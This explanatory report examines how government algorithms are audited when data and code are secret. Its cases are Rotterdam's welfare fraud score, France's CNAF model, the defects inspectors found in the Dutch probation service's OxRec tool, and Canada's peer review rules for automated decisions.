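# Auditing and red-teaming government AI systems when data and code are secret

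## What is an audit of a government AI system, and what has to stay secret?

Governments use software to choose which benefit claims to check and which travellers to question, to match faces against watch lists and, increasingly, to advise the public. Some of these systems learn their rules from past cases; others are formulas short enough to write on one page. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of such a system against stated criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the agency's own promises. The body whose system is examined is called the auditee. Much of the evidence in these audits is secret, and some of it should stay secret.

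Rotterdam's welfare score is a useful first example because outsiders eventually saw nearly all of the system. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they were breaking the benefit rules. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' remarks on physical appearance. The model combined 500 small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, to produce a score between 0 and 1. In an average year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. Some had to send in bank statements, and others got a home visit in which investigators reportedly counted the toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* is the source for these details. The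 investigative newsroom spent two years getting hold of the system.

A deployment is high-risk when a wrong output can deprive someone of their liberty, income, legal status or safety. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists social welfare, law enforcement, biometric identification, medical devices and hiring among the areas that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk. Whether a deployment is high-risk does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) states in *Algoritmes getoetst*, its examination of nine government algorithms, that simple algorithms can affect citizens just as much as complex ones.

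France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, runs a simple AI system. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes a logistic regression, which uses a standard formula to turn a weighted sum of facts about a household into the probability of a large and lasting overpayment. In 2024 the previous version of the score prompted 166,000 checks, which were under 1% of all the agency's checks but 46% of those an inspector made in person.

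### What an auditor asks to see

Lighthouse sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over a working model. The items it shared and those it withheld together make a fair list of what any auditor would want.

| Material | What it can answer | Did Rotterdam provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code that trained the model | How the city built the score, and which tests it wrote | Yes, at the first request |
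| List of variables and their importance | Whether the score relies on protected traits or stand-ins for them | Yes, at the first request |
| Performance reports and staff handbook | What the city knew about the score's errors | Yes, at the first request |
| The trained model file | What score a given person would get | Yes, after about a year |
| Training records | Whom the model learned from | No, on privacy grounds, and then yes, by accident |
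| Whether the people it flagged had committed fraud | Whether mistakes fall more heavily on some groups | No, on privacy grounds |

The city disclosed the training records by accident. It sent charts in a web page instead of the records, but the code behind the charts contained the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. With those records and the model, Lighthouse could compute a group parity metric, which compares how a system treats two groups. Here, it compared the share of women the model flags with the share of men. Lighthouse could not work out whether the flags were wrong more often for women than for men, because that requires the missing last row of the table.

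An auditor with more authority would also ask for the decisions caseworkers made after seeing a score, and would want to talk to staff, because files can't settle every question. Rotterdam's source code included a script to check whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status. When Lighthouse asked, the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Someone who read only the code might have concluded that the city tested for bias.

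According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), the public did not get a full picture of the score until six years after its launch.

### Who examines, and what question they answer

In an in-house audit, staff of the body that builds or uses a system check whether it works as intended. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says CNAF had confirmed to the newsroom that it had never audited its model for bias. CNAF's statisticians later compared the households with the top 5% of scores against all benefit claimants. That study is public because La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights association, and its fellow opponents of the model submitted it to France's highest administrative court, according to their brief, *Mémoire en observations* (2026).

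In a commissioned audit, the auditee chooses and usually pays outsiders to answer a narrower question, whether the system passes the test they were hired to apply. In an independent audit, a body that the auditee neither chooses nor controls checks whether the system meets the criteria, however unwelcome the answer. Rotterdam's Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) did this for the welfare score in 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie*, warned that low literacy could act as a proxy, a variable that stands in for another trait, and so bias the results. The report also found that nobody could trace how the city had settled the ethical questions. Journalists and academics can be independent auditors too, but they cannot compel anyone to cooperate.

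In a peer review, qualified experts from other agencies, universities or organisations judge whether the system's method is sound, usually before launch and at the agency's request. Canada's federal rules require peer review for some automated decisions. In red-teaming, testers attack the system to find the worst that a determined person or program could make it do. If they fail, that is only weak evidence that the system would withstand attacks they didn't try.

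Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, reports that there is no consensus on what an independent auditor is. Her case study is a New York City law that requires employers to commission an "independent" bias audit of their automated hiring tools. If the employer picks and pays the auditor, the audit is commissioned, even if the law calls it independent. Verma and colleagues include independence in their definition of an audit, but they also discuss internal audits for several paragraphs. Many researchers, including Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) in *Access Denied*, avoid the word "independent" by referring to first-, second- and third-party audits, which correspond to in-house, commissioned and independent audits.

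The choice of auditor matters less when there are no standards to audit against. Four British regulators with an interest in digital services jointly concluded in the DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022) that an audit without commonly agreed standards can give advice but no assurance.

### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only enter a case and see the score that comes out. White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's internals, such as its weights, which are the numbers it has learned and uses to turn an input into an output. Access to the source code is separate, because a machine-learning system's code mostly describes how to produce the model and doesn't contain the weights. Lighthouse therefore could not score anybody until it received the model file. For a logistic regression, there can be little difference between having the code and having the model.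 The programs that CNAF published in January 2026 contain the coefficients, so anyone who has a household's data can follow them to work out its score.

Grey-box access lies in between, and researchers define it in two ways. Zaccour and colleagues, following an earlier typology, use the term for a view of some of a model's inner workings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for a view of everything around the model and nothing inside it: logs, standing instructions to the model, the documents it can look up, and records of the actions it took. The second meaning fits an agency that rents a commercial chatbot and has no weights to hand over. An auditor who receives everything the agency has still gets only grey-box access, and only the supplier can provide the rest.

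*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams may have full access while outside researchers often have only black-box access, and *AI Forensics* treats an external regulator as the typical black-box investigator. These papers describe common practice, but the law can give a regulator more access. Britain's competition authority, one of the four DRCF members, can demand data and code from businesses when it opens certain investigations, and can compel individuals to attend interviews.

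Access to documents and staff is a separate dimension, which some researchers call outside-the-box access. Proposals often tie it to model access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), for example, pairs black-box access with minimal information and white-box access with comprehensive information. Real cases don't always fit this pairing. Lighthouse had white-box access to the complete model but no data on outcomes, so it couldn't calculate the error rates for women and men. An auditor with a full record of scores and outcomes could have calculated them without seeing the model.

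### Four reasons for secrecy

**Personal data.** The people who stand to lose are the people in the records. Rotterdam's files covered mental health, debts, addiction and relationships, and an employer or a former partner could do damage with any of it. This reason does not weaken as the software ages, because retiring a model does nothing to make a claimant's medical history less private. Nor does it weaken when the model is simple: a formula with three inputs may still draw on a diagnosis. But it is a reason about records. It covers training data and individual decisions, and barely touches the source code, the list of variables or the overall error rate. (Large models can memorise pieces of their training data, so their weights are not always innocent.)

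**Trade secrets** protect the supplier, which loses out if a rival can copy what it paid to develop. This reason for secrecy is weaker when the system is simple or old. Logistic regression, for example, is a standard textbook method, so a supplier can plausibly own only its choice of variables and its work cleaning the data. A version that is no longer sold has little left to protect, unless the current product was developed from it. If an agency built the system itself, there may be no commercial interest at all.

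When outsiders cannot check a supplier's product, the public body that relies on it bears the consequences. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard used a fraud-detection algorithm from the company Totta Data Lab. The research institute TNO examined the algorithm and found it hard to establish whether the company was meeting the legal requirements, including those on transparency. It also found that the program gave different results for the same input. Nissewaard stopped using the algorithm, according to the government's answer to parliamentary questions, published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

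**Gaming and attack.** If people know what a system checks for, some will evade it, which harms taxpayers, honest claimants or, where the system screens for weapons, people nearby. How serious this risk is depends on whether people can change the inputs. Claimants can't change their age to lower a welfare score. In CNAF's formula, a student child in the household raises the score and an income above one and a half times the minimum wage lowers it. A claimant could lie about either, but data from employers and social-protection bodies now fill in much of the income declaration, which leaves fewer opportunities to misreport income.

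A retired model is of little help to people trying to game the system unless its successor relies on the same signals. CNAF published its new code on 15 January 2026, the month the new model went into service. According to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF was still defending the secrecy of the disputed code in court five days later, and when the association wrote its brief, it had not yet received the older model it had formally requested. Whatever CNAF's reason was, fear of gaming would have been a reason to release the retired model and keep the live one secret.

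Old findings about large language models are less safe to disclose than old findings about other systems, because a trick that breaks one model often works on related models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some AI companies already withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A threat model describes who might misuse a system, how, and with what resources.

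Disclosing **classified information** can harm intelligence sources, police or military operations, and the people who carry them out. Even a one-line watch-list rule may reveal which communications an agency can read. The case for secrecy weakens as the source or method ages, not as the software does, and a source or method may outlast several generations of software. Outsiders can't easily judge the risk of disclosure because the evidence of harm is usually classified too.

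Lighthouse found that agencies and companies can be reluctant to commission public audits for fear of a bad result. Auditors should not treat fear of embarrassment as a fifth reason for secrecy, though it can easily be mistaken for one of the other four.

### Secret from the public, secret from the auditor

None of these four reasons for not publishing something is enough on its own to justify keeping it from an auditor. Agencies that treat publication and auditor access as the same thing withhold far more than they need to.

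Zaccour and colleagues note that removing names and other direct identifiers from personal data does not protect it enough for public release, but can be enough for auditors with privileged access, provided formal audit standards are in place. Whether the same records are safe to share depends on who reads them and under what obligations. A supplier's method can go to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement and does not work for a competitor. Fraud signals can go to someone who will not be filing a claim. Classified material requires an auditor with a security clearance, which greatly reduces the number of eligible auditors but still leaves some. Brundage and colleagues, who write about AI companies rather than governments, observe that firms routinely open sensitive files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. They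 suggest that a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the auditee's premises, and that the public receive a summary or redacted report while the full report goes to the board and in some cases to a regulator.

Under freedom-of-information law, an agency must generally be ready to release to everyone whatever it releases to one requester. Rotterdam therefore had to treat a newsroom's request for training data much as it would have treated a request to post the data online. As a result, journalists get only the access the public gets, even when they are doing an auditor's work.

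Publishing a system's code does not amount to an audit. CNAF's code is on its website, and it shows that receiving the minimum-income benefit raises a household's score, other things being equal. Finding out how often the score is wrong, and for whom, requires records that nobody should post online. In La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the claimants welcomed the release but said that transparency alone was not enough.

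When an auditor's access is confidential, the public cannot check what the auditor saw and has to trust the auditor instead of the agency. Each additional reader also raises the risk that a secret gets out, although in Rotterdam the leak came from the city itself.

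## What do independent auditors find that in-house checks miss?

From 2018 until 2025, the Dutch probation service used a risk score with two of its formulas swapped, and the error went unnoticed until outside inspectors found it. An agency's own staff should be its best auditors, because they can open every file without invoking a legal right of access, ask the developer what a line of code is for, and stop a launch before the system has scored anyone. Outsiders usually arrive later and see less.

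### How an in-house audit works

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out the best-known method for in-house auditing. The audit team starts with scoping, where it establishes what the system is for and whom it could harm. It then maps the people involved, from the engineers to those the system will affect, so that it knows whom to talk to. In the artifact collection stage, it gathers the documents a well-run project should have produced, such as a description of the training data and a record of the model's known weaknesses, and counts any missing document as a finding. During testing, it runs the system and tries to make it fail. In the final stage, reflection, the team weighs the risks it found and agrees with the developers on what they must fix, which may lead to a decision not to launch.

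The big advantage of in-house checks is that a team can do all of them before launch. The team can also rerun its tests whenever the software changes, while an outside audit describes only the version the auditor saw. In-house checks are the earliest and cheapest way to catch and fix ordinary programming mistakes.

An in-house team's weakness is that its findings often go to people who want the system to go live. They can overrule the team, never ask it to start, or leave a finished test unused, as Rotterdam did with its bias script.

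| | In-house audit | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before launch and after every change | Usually after launch, and seldom repeated |
| Access | Potentially everything the agency holds | Whatever the law compels or the agency grants |
| Knowledge of the system | Deep, but staff may share the developers' assumptions | Shallow at first, with fewer assumptions to unlearn |
| Incentives | The auditors' own managers may want a pass | The auditor loses nothing if the system fails |
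| Power to publish | Little, unless management agrees | Often considerable |
| Cost | Staff time, spread over the project | Months of specialist work, much of it spent learning the system |

These are only tendencies. An in-house team that can go directly to the board, for example, may have more influence than a journalist with no right to see anything.

### A score for the risk of reoffending

The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service advise prosecutors and judges on how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend, and on which conditions, such as treatment or a ban on visiting a certain place, would reduce the risk. From 2018, their staff had to fill in OxRec, a scoring tool from the University of Oxford, whenever they prepared such advice. In 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year.

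The country's Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) independently audited OxRec between January and October 2025, in its first investigation of algorithms. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, is the source for what follows about the tool's workings and defects.

OxRec uses thirteen facts about a person, including age, sex, income, time in detention and drug misuse. Each answer carries a weight, and the software adds up the weights. The developers estimated them from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, using Cox regression, a statistical method for relating people's characteristics to how soon something happens to them. In a Cox model the total works as an exponent:

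rate of reoffending = baseline rate × e^total

For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total, which makes a woman's rate about a quarter of an otherwise identical man's (e^−1.364 ≈ 0.26). Drug misuse adds 0.4117, which raises the rate by about half (e^0.4117 ≈ 1.51). A final formula, with one version for prisoners and another for everyone else, turns the total into a probability of reoffending within one or two years. For reoffending of any kind, a probability below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium, and above 50% as high.

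### Three defects

The inspectors read the source code, the version history and the functional design, the document that sets out what the software should do. They found that the software had swapped two formulas, using the one for prisoners on people who were not prisoners, and vice versa. As a result, it estimated a lower risk of reoffending for prisoners than the developers intended, and a higher risk for everyone else.

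The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in detention as a non-prisoner. For general reoffending, it used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse instead of the 0.571 the developers had published. Once exponentiated, the lower weight understates a drug user's rate of reoffending by about 6%. All three defects had existed since the service began using the tool in 2018.

The six-month error did no damage while the swap was in place. The software wrongly classified short-term prisoners as non-prisoners, but the swap then gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. Fixing only the swap would have given these people the wrong formula for the first time.

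The inspectors also objected to several things the service had done knowingly. The original OxRec included migration background, which the service left out because scoring people by ethnicity would breach the constitution. It did this by giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for having a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The service also left out severe mental illness, for which the Dutch validation study had no data, so the software treated everyone as free of it. People with a psychosis therefore got scores that were too low. Giving everyone the same value for a variable is normal when estimating the risk of a whole population, but it produces errors in individual scores. The right way to remove a variable is to retrain the model without it, since the weights depend on one another.

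Eleven of the thirteen variables were also defined differently in the Netherlands from the definitions used to set the weights. For example, the developers counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch probation officers included volunteers and people looking after their children.

### What the 21% measures

To estimate the effect of all this, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did it.

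| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 percentage points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 percentage points | 0.8 points |

The errors are smaller for violent reoffending because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners are closer together there, so swapping them matters less.

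The inspectors report that OxRec reached another category in about 21% of cases, but these cases are possible combinations of answers, not people the service scored. The inspectors describe no weighting to make the mix resemble the real caseload. In a complete grid of combinations, half of the rows have any given yes-or-no trait, so half of the simulated people would have a severe mental illness. Three of OxRec's four bands for time in detention are for six months or longer, so long-serving prisoners probably fill most of the grid. The swap understated these prisoners' risk, but it overstated the risk of suspects who have never been to prison, and the service's real clients include such suspects. The inspectors' conclusion that OxRec mostly underestimated risk may therefore not hold for actual cases, and the true share of wrong categories could be higher or lower than 21%.

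The 21% also includes mismatches that programming mistakes did not cause. The simulation includes the effect of the two missing variables, and its benchmark is the original tool, which used migration background. Some of the mismatches therefore come from the service's decision not to score people on their origins, which nobody wants to reverse. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's formal response, attributes the whole figure to software defects, as does the summary at the front of the inspectors' own report.

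The press release was even less accurate. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) states that the risk was wrong in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", which rounds 21% up and treats hypothetical combinations as reports on real people. The Inspectorate does not explain the difference. It may have counted combinations with a wrong category for either kind of reoffending, a share that must lie between 21% and 27%, depending on how far the two groups overlap. Both sets of figures appear in a parliamentary exchange between Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*. Struijs, an opposition member from 50PLUS, asked about a quarter of cases, and Van Bruggen, the state secretary, answered with 21% and 6% without remarking on the difference.

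### What each kind of access could reveal

Anyone could have found many of OxRec's problems by reading published material. The developers had published the formula and weights, the age and origin of the Swedish data, the differences in definitions, and how much worse the tool performed in the Netherlands. The usual measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, a drop from "reasonable" to "limited" on the scale that Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid uses.

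Professor Gijs van Dijck also needed only the published papers to warn, in a Dutch law journal in 2020, that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling. One of its variables is a score for the person's neighbourhood, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. But he could not have learned from the papers that the service's software departed from the published formula.

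Black-box access would have exposed the swap. A tester could have invented a person, calculated the risk by hand from the published formula, and compared it with the software's result for the same answers. A handful of invented people would have been enough, because the inspectors found that the software's probability was never exactly right and was typically off by five or six percentage points for general reoffending. Entering the same person with and without a drug problem, for a range of people, would have pointed to the wrong drug weight. With a secret model, the tester would have had no public formula to compare with and so no way to tell that the results were wrong.

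Probation officers had black-box access every working day but could not have noticed the problem. Their screens showed a percentage and a category but not the weights behind them, and officers often never learn whether the people they advise on reoffend.

No amount of black-box testing would have revealed the six-month error, because the swap cancelled it out and the software's treatment of short-term prisoners looked correct. Auditors need the source code to find a defect like that, and the version history to learn how long it has been there, which the current code doesn't show.

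Other findings came from documents and conversations and required no technical access. European data protection law requires an impact assessment for software that profiles people. The service had one for its advisory work as a whole, but it didn't mention algorithms. A training podcast told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and suggested that they might adjust that judgement if the OxRec score was a point or two from the next category. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed gave the score as much weight as their own assessment. The software asked officers for their judgement immediately after showing them the score. Usage records showed that their final judgement matched OxRec's category 78% of the time, but not how often they would have agreed without seeing the score.

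The inspectors compared several tools and found that "high" risk can mean different things on each. For men accused or convicted of sex offences, the service also uses three simple questionnaires that give each answer a whole number of points. The inspectors found no programming defects in how the software scored them. But on one, the STATIC-99R, "high" risk starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while on OxRec it starts at 50% for general reoffending and 30% for violent reoffending. Officers see no percentage for the STATIC-99R, so they can easily misread what "high" means.

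The inspectors concluded that OxRec could discriminate because two of its variables, neighbourhood score and income level, are on the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' list of likely proxies for race or nationality. They did not measure whether people with a migration background actually got worse or less accurate scores, which would have required records of real people, their backgrounds and whether they reoffended.

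### Why the service did not find out for itself

Before launch, the service had OxRec's developer test it on the records of 15,401 Dutch people. The developer found that the tool greatly overestimated their risk and scaled everyone's result down. This was serious work, but the developer was examining its own formula. The service then put the formula into its own software and had too few tests to notice that the software didn't match the formula. Calling a tool "validated" can hide this kind of error, because a validation study measures how well a formula predicts, not whether an agency has programmed it correctly.

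An in-house team following Raji and colleagues' method would have had several chances to catch the error. Collecting the artifacts would have revealed that the impact assessment was missing, and working through one prisoner's assessment by hand during testing would probably have exposed the swap. But no in-house audit took place. According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, no person or committee was responsible for the algorithms, and the little expertise available was spread across the three organisations. If officers used OxRec as often in earlier years as in 2023 and 2024, the software produced around 300,000 faulty assessments before anyone checked it.

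Van Dijck's 2020 warning about proxies for ethnicity was an obvious reason to check for them. The service replied in the same journal that its version of OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, which was true but did not address proxies. Seena Fazel, lead author of the studies that developed and validated OxRec, was one of the reply's three writers. Members of parliament asked whether the ministry or the service was testing for indirect ethnic profiling. Dekker (2020), the minister responsible, took the view that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status. The inspectors note that neither the minister nor the service gave any reason why the score could not also be a proxy for ethnicity.

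The response also played down the neighbourhood score by pointing out that it moved the probability by only 0 to 2% on average. That argument later counted against the service. The human rights institute's framework allows an agency to use a likely proxy only if, among other things, it substantially improves the predictions, which a variable with so small an effect will probably not do.

The inspectors still praised the service for being open about OxRec. The formula was public, and every report to the court stated that the officer had used the tool and gave the result. The inspectors found references to its estimates in 97 published judgments. For seven years, judges, defence lawyers and academics could see that the tool was in use and how it was supposed to work, but nobody compared the published formula with the running software.

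### What happened next

In July 2025, the inspectors told the boards of the three organisations about their first findings. The service corrected the swap that autumn. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid mentions a few other adjustments without specifying them, so it is unclear whether the six-month error, which the swap had been masking, was fixed at the same time.

The final report recommended repairing all the defects as soon as possible and suspending OxRec if that would take long. The service suspended it on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out and some seven months after the first warning. Struijs and Van Bruggen write that the state secretary, when asked why this had not happened sooner, said the change affected many officers' daily work and the service needed time to prepare new working arrangements. Officers now assess the risk without OxRec, for example by having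 a colleague check their judgement.

The ministry wants the service to use OxRec again once it has made all the improvements, including a full check of the software. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the tool is in use again.

The government also says it cannot establish whether the defects changed the advice, let alone the sentences, because each report rests on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct. That is a fair point about the advice, but not about the scores. The inspectors observe that the service could have retrained OxRec on data it had collected since 2018, which suggests that the officers' answers still exist. If so, the service could recalculate the old scores and count how many real people it had put in the wrong category, which would be far more informative than the 21%.

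### Outside auditors can be wrong too

The inspectors' firmest legal conclusion, which has been challenged, is that OxRec is a high-risk AI system under the European Union's AI Act. By their reading, this classification gives the service until August 2030 to meet most of the requirements. The service had maintained that OxRec was not an AI system because it does not keep learning while in use. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) reject this defence, as the inspectors did, because the Act covers systems that stop learning at launch.

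They are less sure about the rest. Under the Act, an AI system must be able to infer how to produce its output. The inspectors reasoned that OxRec qualifies because Cox regression derived its weights from data, whereas people devised the rules of the three questionnaires for sex offences. Bijlsma and colleagues find this distinction unconvincing because the questionnaires are also based on statistical research. The inspectors relied on non-binding European Commission guidelines, and a narrower reading that excludes OxRec from the Act is defensible. The broad reading could extend the Act to everyday statistical methods in education, finance and medicine, while the narrow one could exempt software that affects people's liberty, in a field that the Act explicitly lists as high-risk. The EU's Court of Justice will ultimately have to decide.

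The dispute shows why publishing audits is useful. The Inspectorate released its report together with the service's objections and its own replies, so outsiders could check both sides' reasoning. An in-house audit that reached the same conclusion would normally have stayed unpublished, leaving outsiders unable to check it for mistakes.

### How typical is OxRec?

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, audited nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that three met all the basic requirements. Two years later, it surveyed AI use across central government and counted 433 systems. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. The Court also noted that agencies have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, because the AI Act places its heaviest obligations on high-risk ones.

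OxRec shows how that incentive can work, whether or not anyone acts in bad faith. The probation service concluded that the tool was not an AI system, so it took no steps to prepare for the Act. The case also shows a weakness of surveys, because agencies can report only what they know and recognise as AI, and an agency that has never tested its software will honestly report no defects.

Both sets of figures describe an earlier situation. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the bodies under its responsibility have had their high-risk AI systems and other high-impact algorithms in the national algorithm register since the end of 2025. Outsiders can use the register to see which systems exist and where to look, but it would not have revealed the swapped formulas.

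These audits can't show how often government software fails, because there are few of them and auditors tend to pick systems that worry them. The Inspectorate started from seven algorithms at the probation service and closely examined the four that predict reoffending, because errors there could do the most harm. Most of the audited systems were already in use, so the audits also provide little evidence of what checks before launch had prevented. When an in-house team finds a swapped formula before launch, someone corrects it and the public never hears of it. The published record therefore contains the failures of in-house auditing and hardly any of its successes, so nobody can calculate from it what share of defects in-house auditors miss.

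## How does peer review work, and how independent is it?

Canada's federal government requires peer review for many of the systems that help decide who gets a benefit, a permit or entry to the country. The rule is in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The directive was issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for other federal departments. The secretariat has amended the directive three times, most recently on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

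The directive applies to simple software as well as machine learning. It covers any system in live use that makes an administrative decision about a person or business, or an assessment that contributes to one. Such decisions include approving a drug for sale and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) confirms that the rules cover even programs that only alert an official to something unusual or match data from different sources.

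### Which systems need a reviewer

The team building a system fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. It publishes the second set of answers. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, such as whether the decision is reversible and whether the system uses personal information, worth up to 169 points in total. The team's score, as a percentage, puts the project on one of four levels.

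| Level | Impact | Score | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | None |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert, one report |
| III | High | 51–75% | At least one expert, one report |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, at least two independent reports |

Another 41 questions cover safeguards and are worth up to 77 points. A team that earns at least 80% of those points gets 15% off its risk score, which can be enough to remove the need for a review. For example, a project with 48 of 169 risk points scores 28%, which puts it at Level II, where a reviewer is required. The deduction lowers its score to 40.8 points, or 24%, so it no longer needs one.

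The team answers all these questions about its own project. The secretariat tells it to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question it can't answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it also means that a team that knows little about its system's risks can end up with a low risk score.

A peer reviewer's first task is to check the answers in a project's impact assessment, but a project that wrongly rates itself Level I never gets a reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in employment insurance list no staff training requirement and call for only a general published explanation, which matches Level I. That rating may well be right, but the directive did not require an outside expert to confirm it.

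### From choosing a reviewer to publishing the report

The directive covers peer review in one clause and one row of a table. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, published in January 2025, gives the practical detail. It draws on a 2020 report by researchers Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar.

The department that wants to use the system finds the reviewers. They can come from another government body, a university, a civil society organisation or a company. For Level IV, the directive's 2023 text limits government experts to those from three federal bodies: the National Research Council, Statistics Canada and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Reviewers should have at least five years of relevant work experience, although the department may accept a mix of education and experience instead.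 They must also hold a security clearance or be able to get one. The secretariat wants the review to cover both technical and ethical questions, so it strongly recommends using several experts even where the directive requires only one.

The department and the reviewer then sign an agreement on scope, deadlines and clearances. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. The review should start early enough for the team to fix any problems it finds, but late enough for the reviewer to assess the system that will go live.

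Next, the department hands over its file. Besides the questionnaire, this should include the origin and known flaws of the data, the results of bias tests, the privacy and security assessments, a record of the other models the team considered, and system documents such as the source code. If a company built the system, the department has to get the documents from the company. The department should also volunteer any weaknesses it knows about, such as incomplete training data.

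If the reviewer finds a mistake in the questionnaire that could change the impact level, the review stops until the department deals with it, because the level determines which rules apply. The reviewer then works through a checklist that runs from data quality and fairness to staff training. The reviewer's report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones, such as using a metric when a better one is available. It names the reviewers, their employers and the version of the model they examined.

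The project lead writes a response explaining what the department will change and, if it rejects any recommendations, why. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, considers the review and the response before launch, but the reviewer has no power to stop the launch. The department must publish the review before the system goes live but does not have to publish its response. Under the 2023 text, a Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

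### What reviewers see and what the public sees

Canada's procedure separates access for reviewers from publication, which freedom-of-information law did not allow Rotterdam to do. Once reviewers have a clearance and have promised to keep the material confidential, they can read documents that the department would never post online.

Reviewers may still not see everything. If they need data, the department can first remove identifying details, and must then work out with the reviewer whether the remaining data are good enough for the purpose. The guide says reviewers should have access to the model "where possible" and that the department should tell them about intellectual property and licence restrictions. A licence is the most likely reason for a department to refuse a reviewer access to the model.

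The directive tries to prevent this problem at the time of purchase. A department that uses proprietary software must obtain and safeguard every released version. The government must also keep the right to access and test the software when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and to let outside parties do the same, with safeguards against leaks. The clause does not mention peer review, but it does cover an "examination". A department that leaves these rights out of the contract will have little to offer a reviewer later.

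When the review is finished, the directive lets the department publish either the complete report or a plain-language summary. Under the stricter guide, the department should publish a summary only when security, intellectual property or privacy limits disclosure, and should clearly justify doing so. But the guide is only advice, so a department could publish a summary without a justification and still comply with the directive. The department also writes the summary, in consultation with the reviewer, so people who read it get the department's account of the reviewer's findings.

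The original rule did not require departments to publish anything about a review, so even a summary is an improvement. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies called this a missed opportunity to build public trust. They worked on AI policy at the secretariat and were giving their team's view, not the government's. They proposed a summary as the minimum because reviewers may have signed non-disclosure agreements about a supplier's code, and some systems built in-house are classified. The government made publication compulsory in April 2023.

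### The source-code clause

The 2023 text of the directive also required departments to release custom source code owned by the government. It exempted code that processes data classified as Secret, Top Secret or Protected C (the highest grade for sensitive information outside national security), and code that would be exempt from disclosure under the Access to Information Act. Departments could also restrict access to the code they released.

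The first exemption was broader than secrecy required because it depended on the data and not on the code, and a program that sorts secret records need not contain any secrets. The clause also did not apply to code that a supplier owned, however important the decision.

In *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed deleting the clause on releasing source code. Its stated reason was consistency, since the government had already rescinded the older rules on releasing other source code and automated decision systems were the only ones left with such a duty. The secretariat did not argue that publishing code had done any harm.

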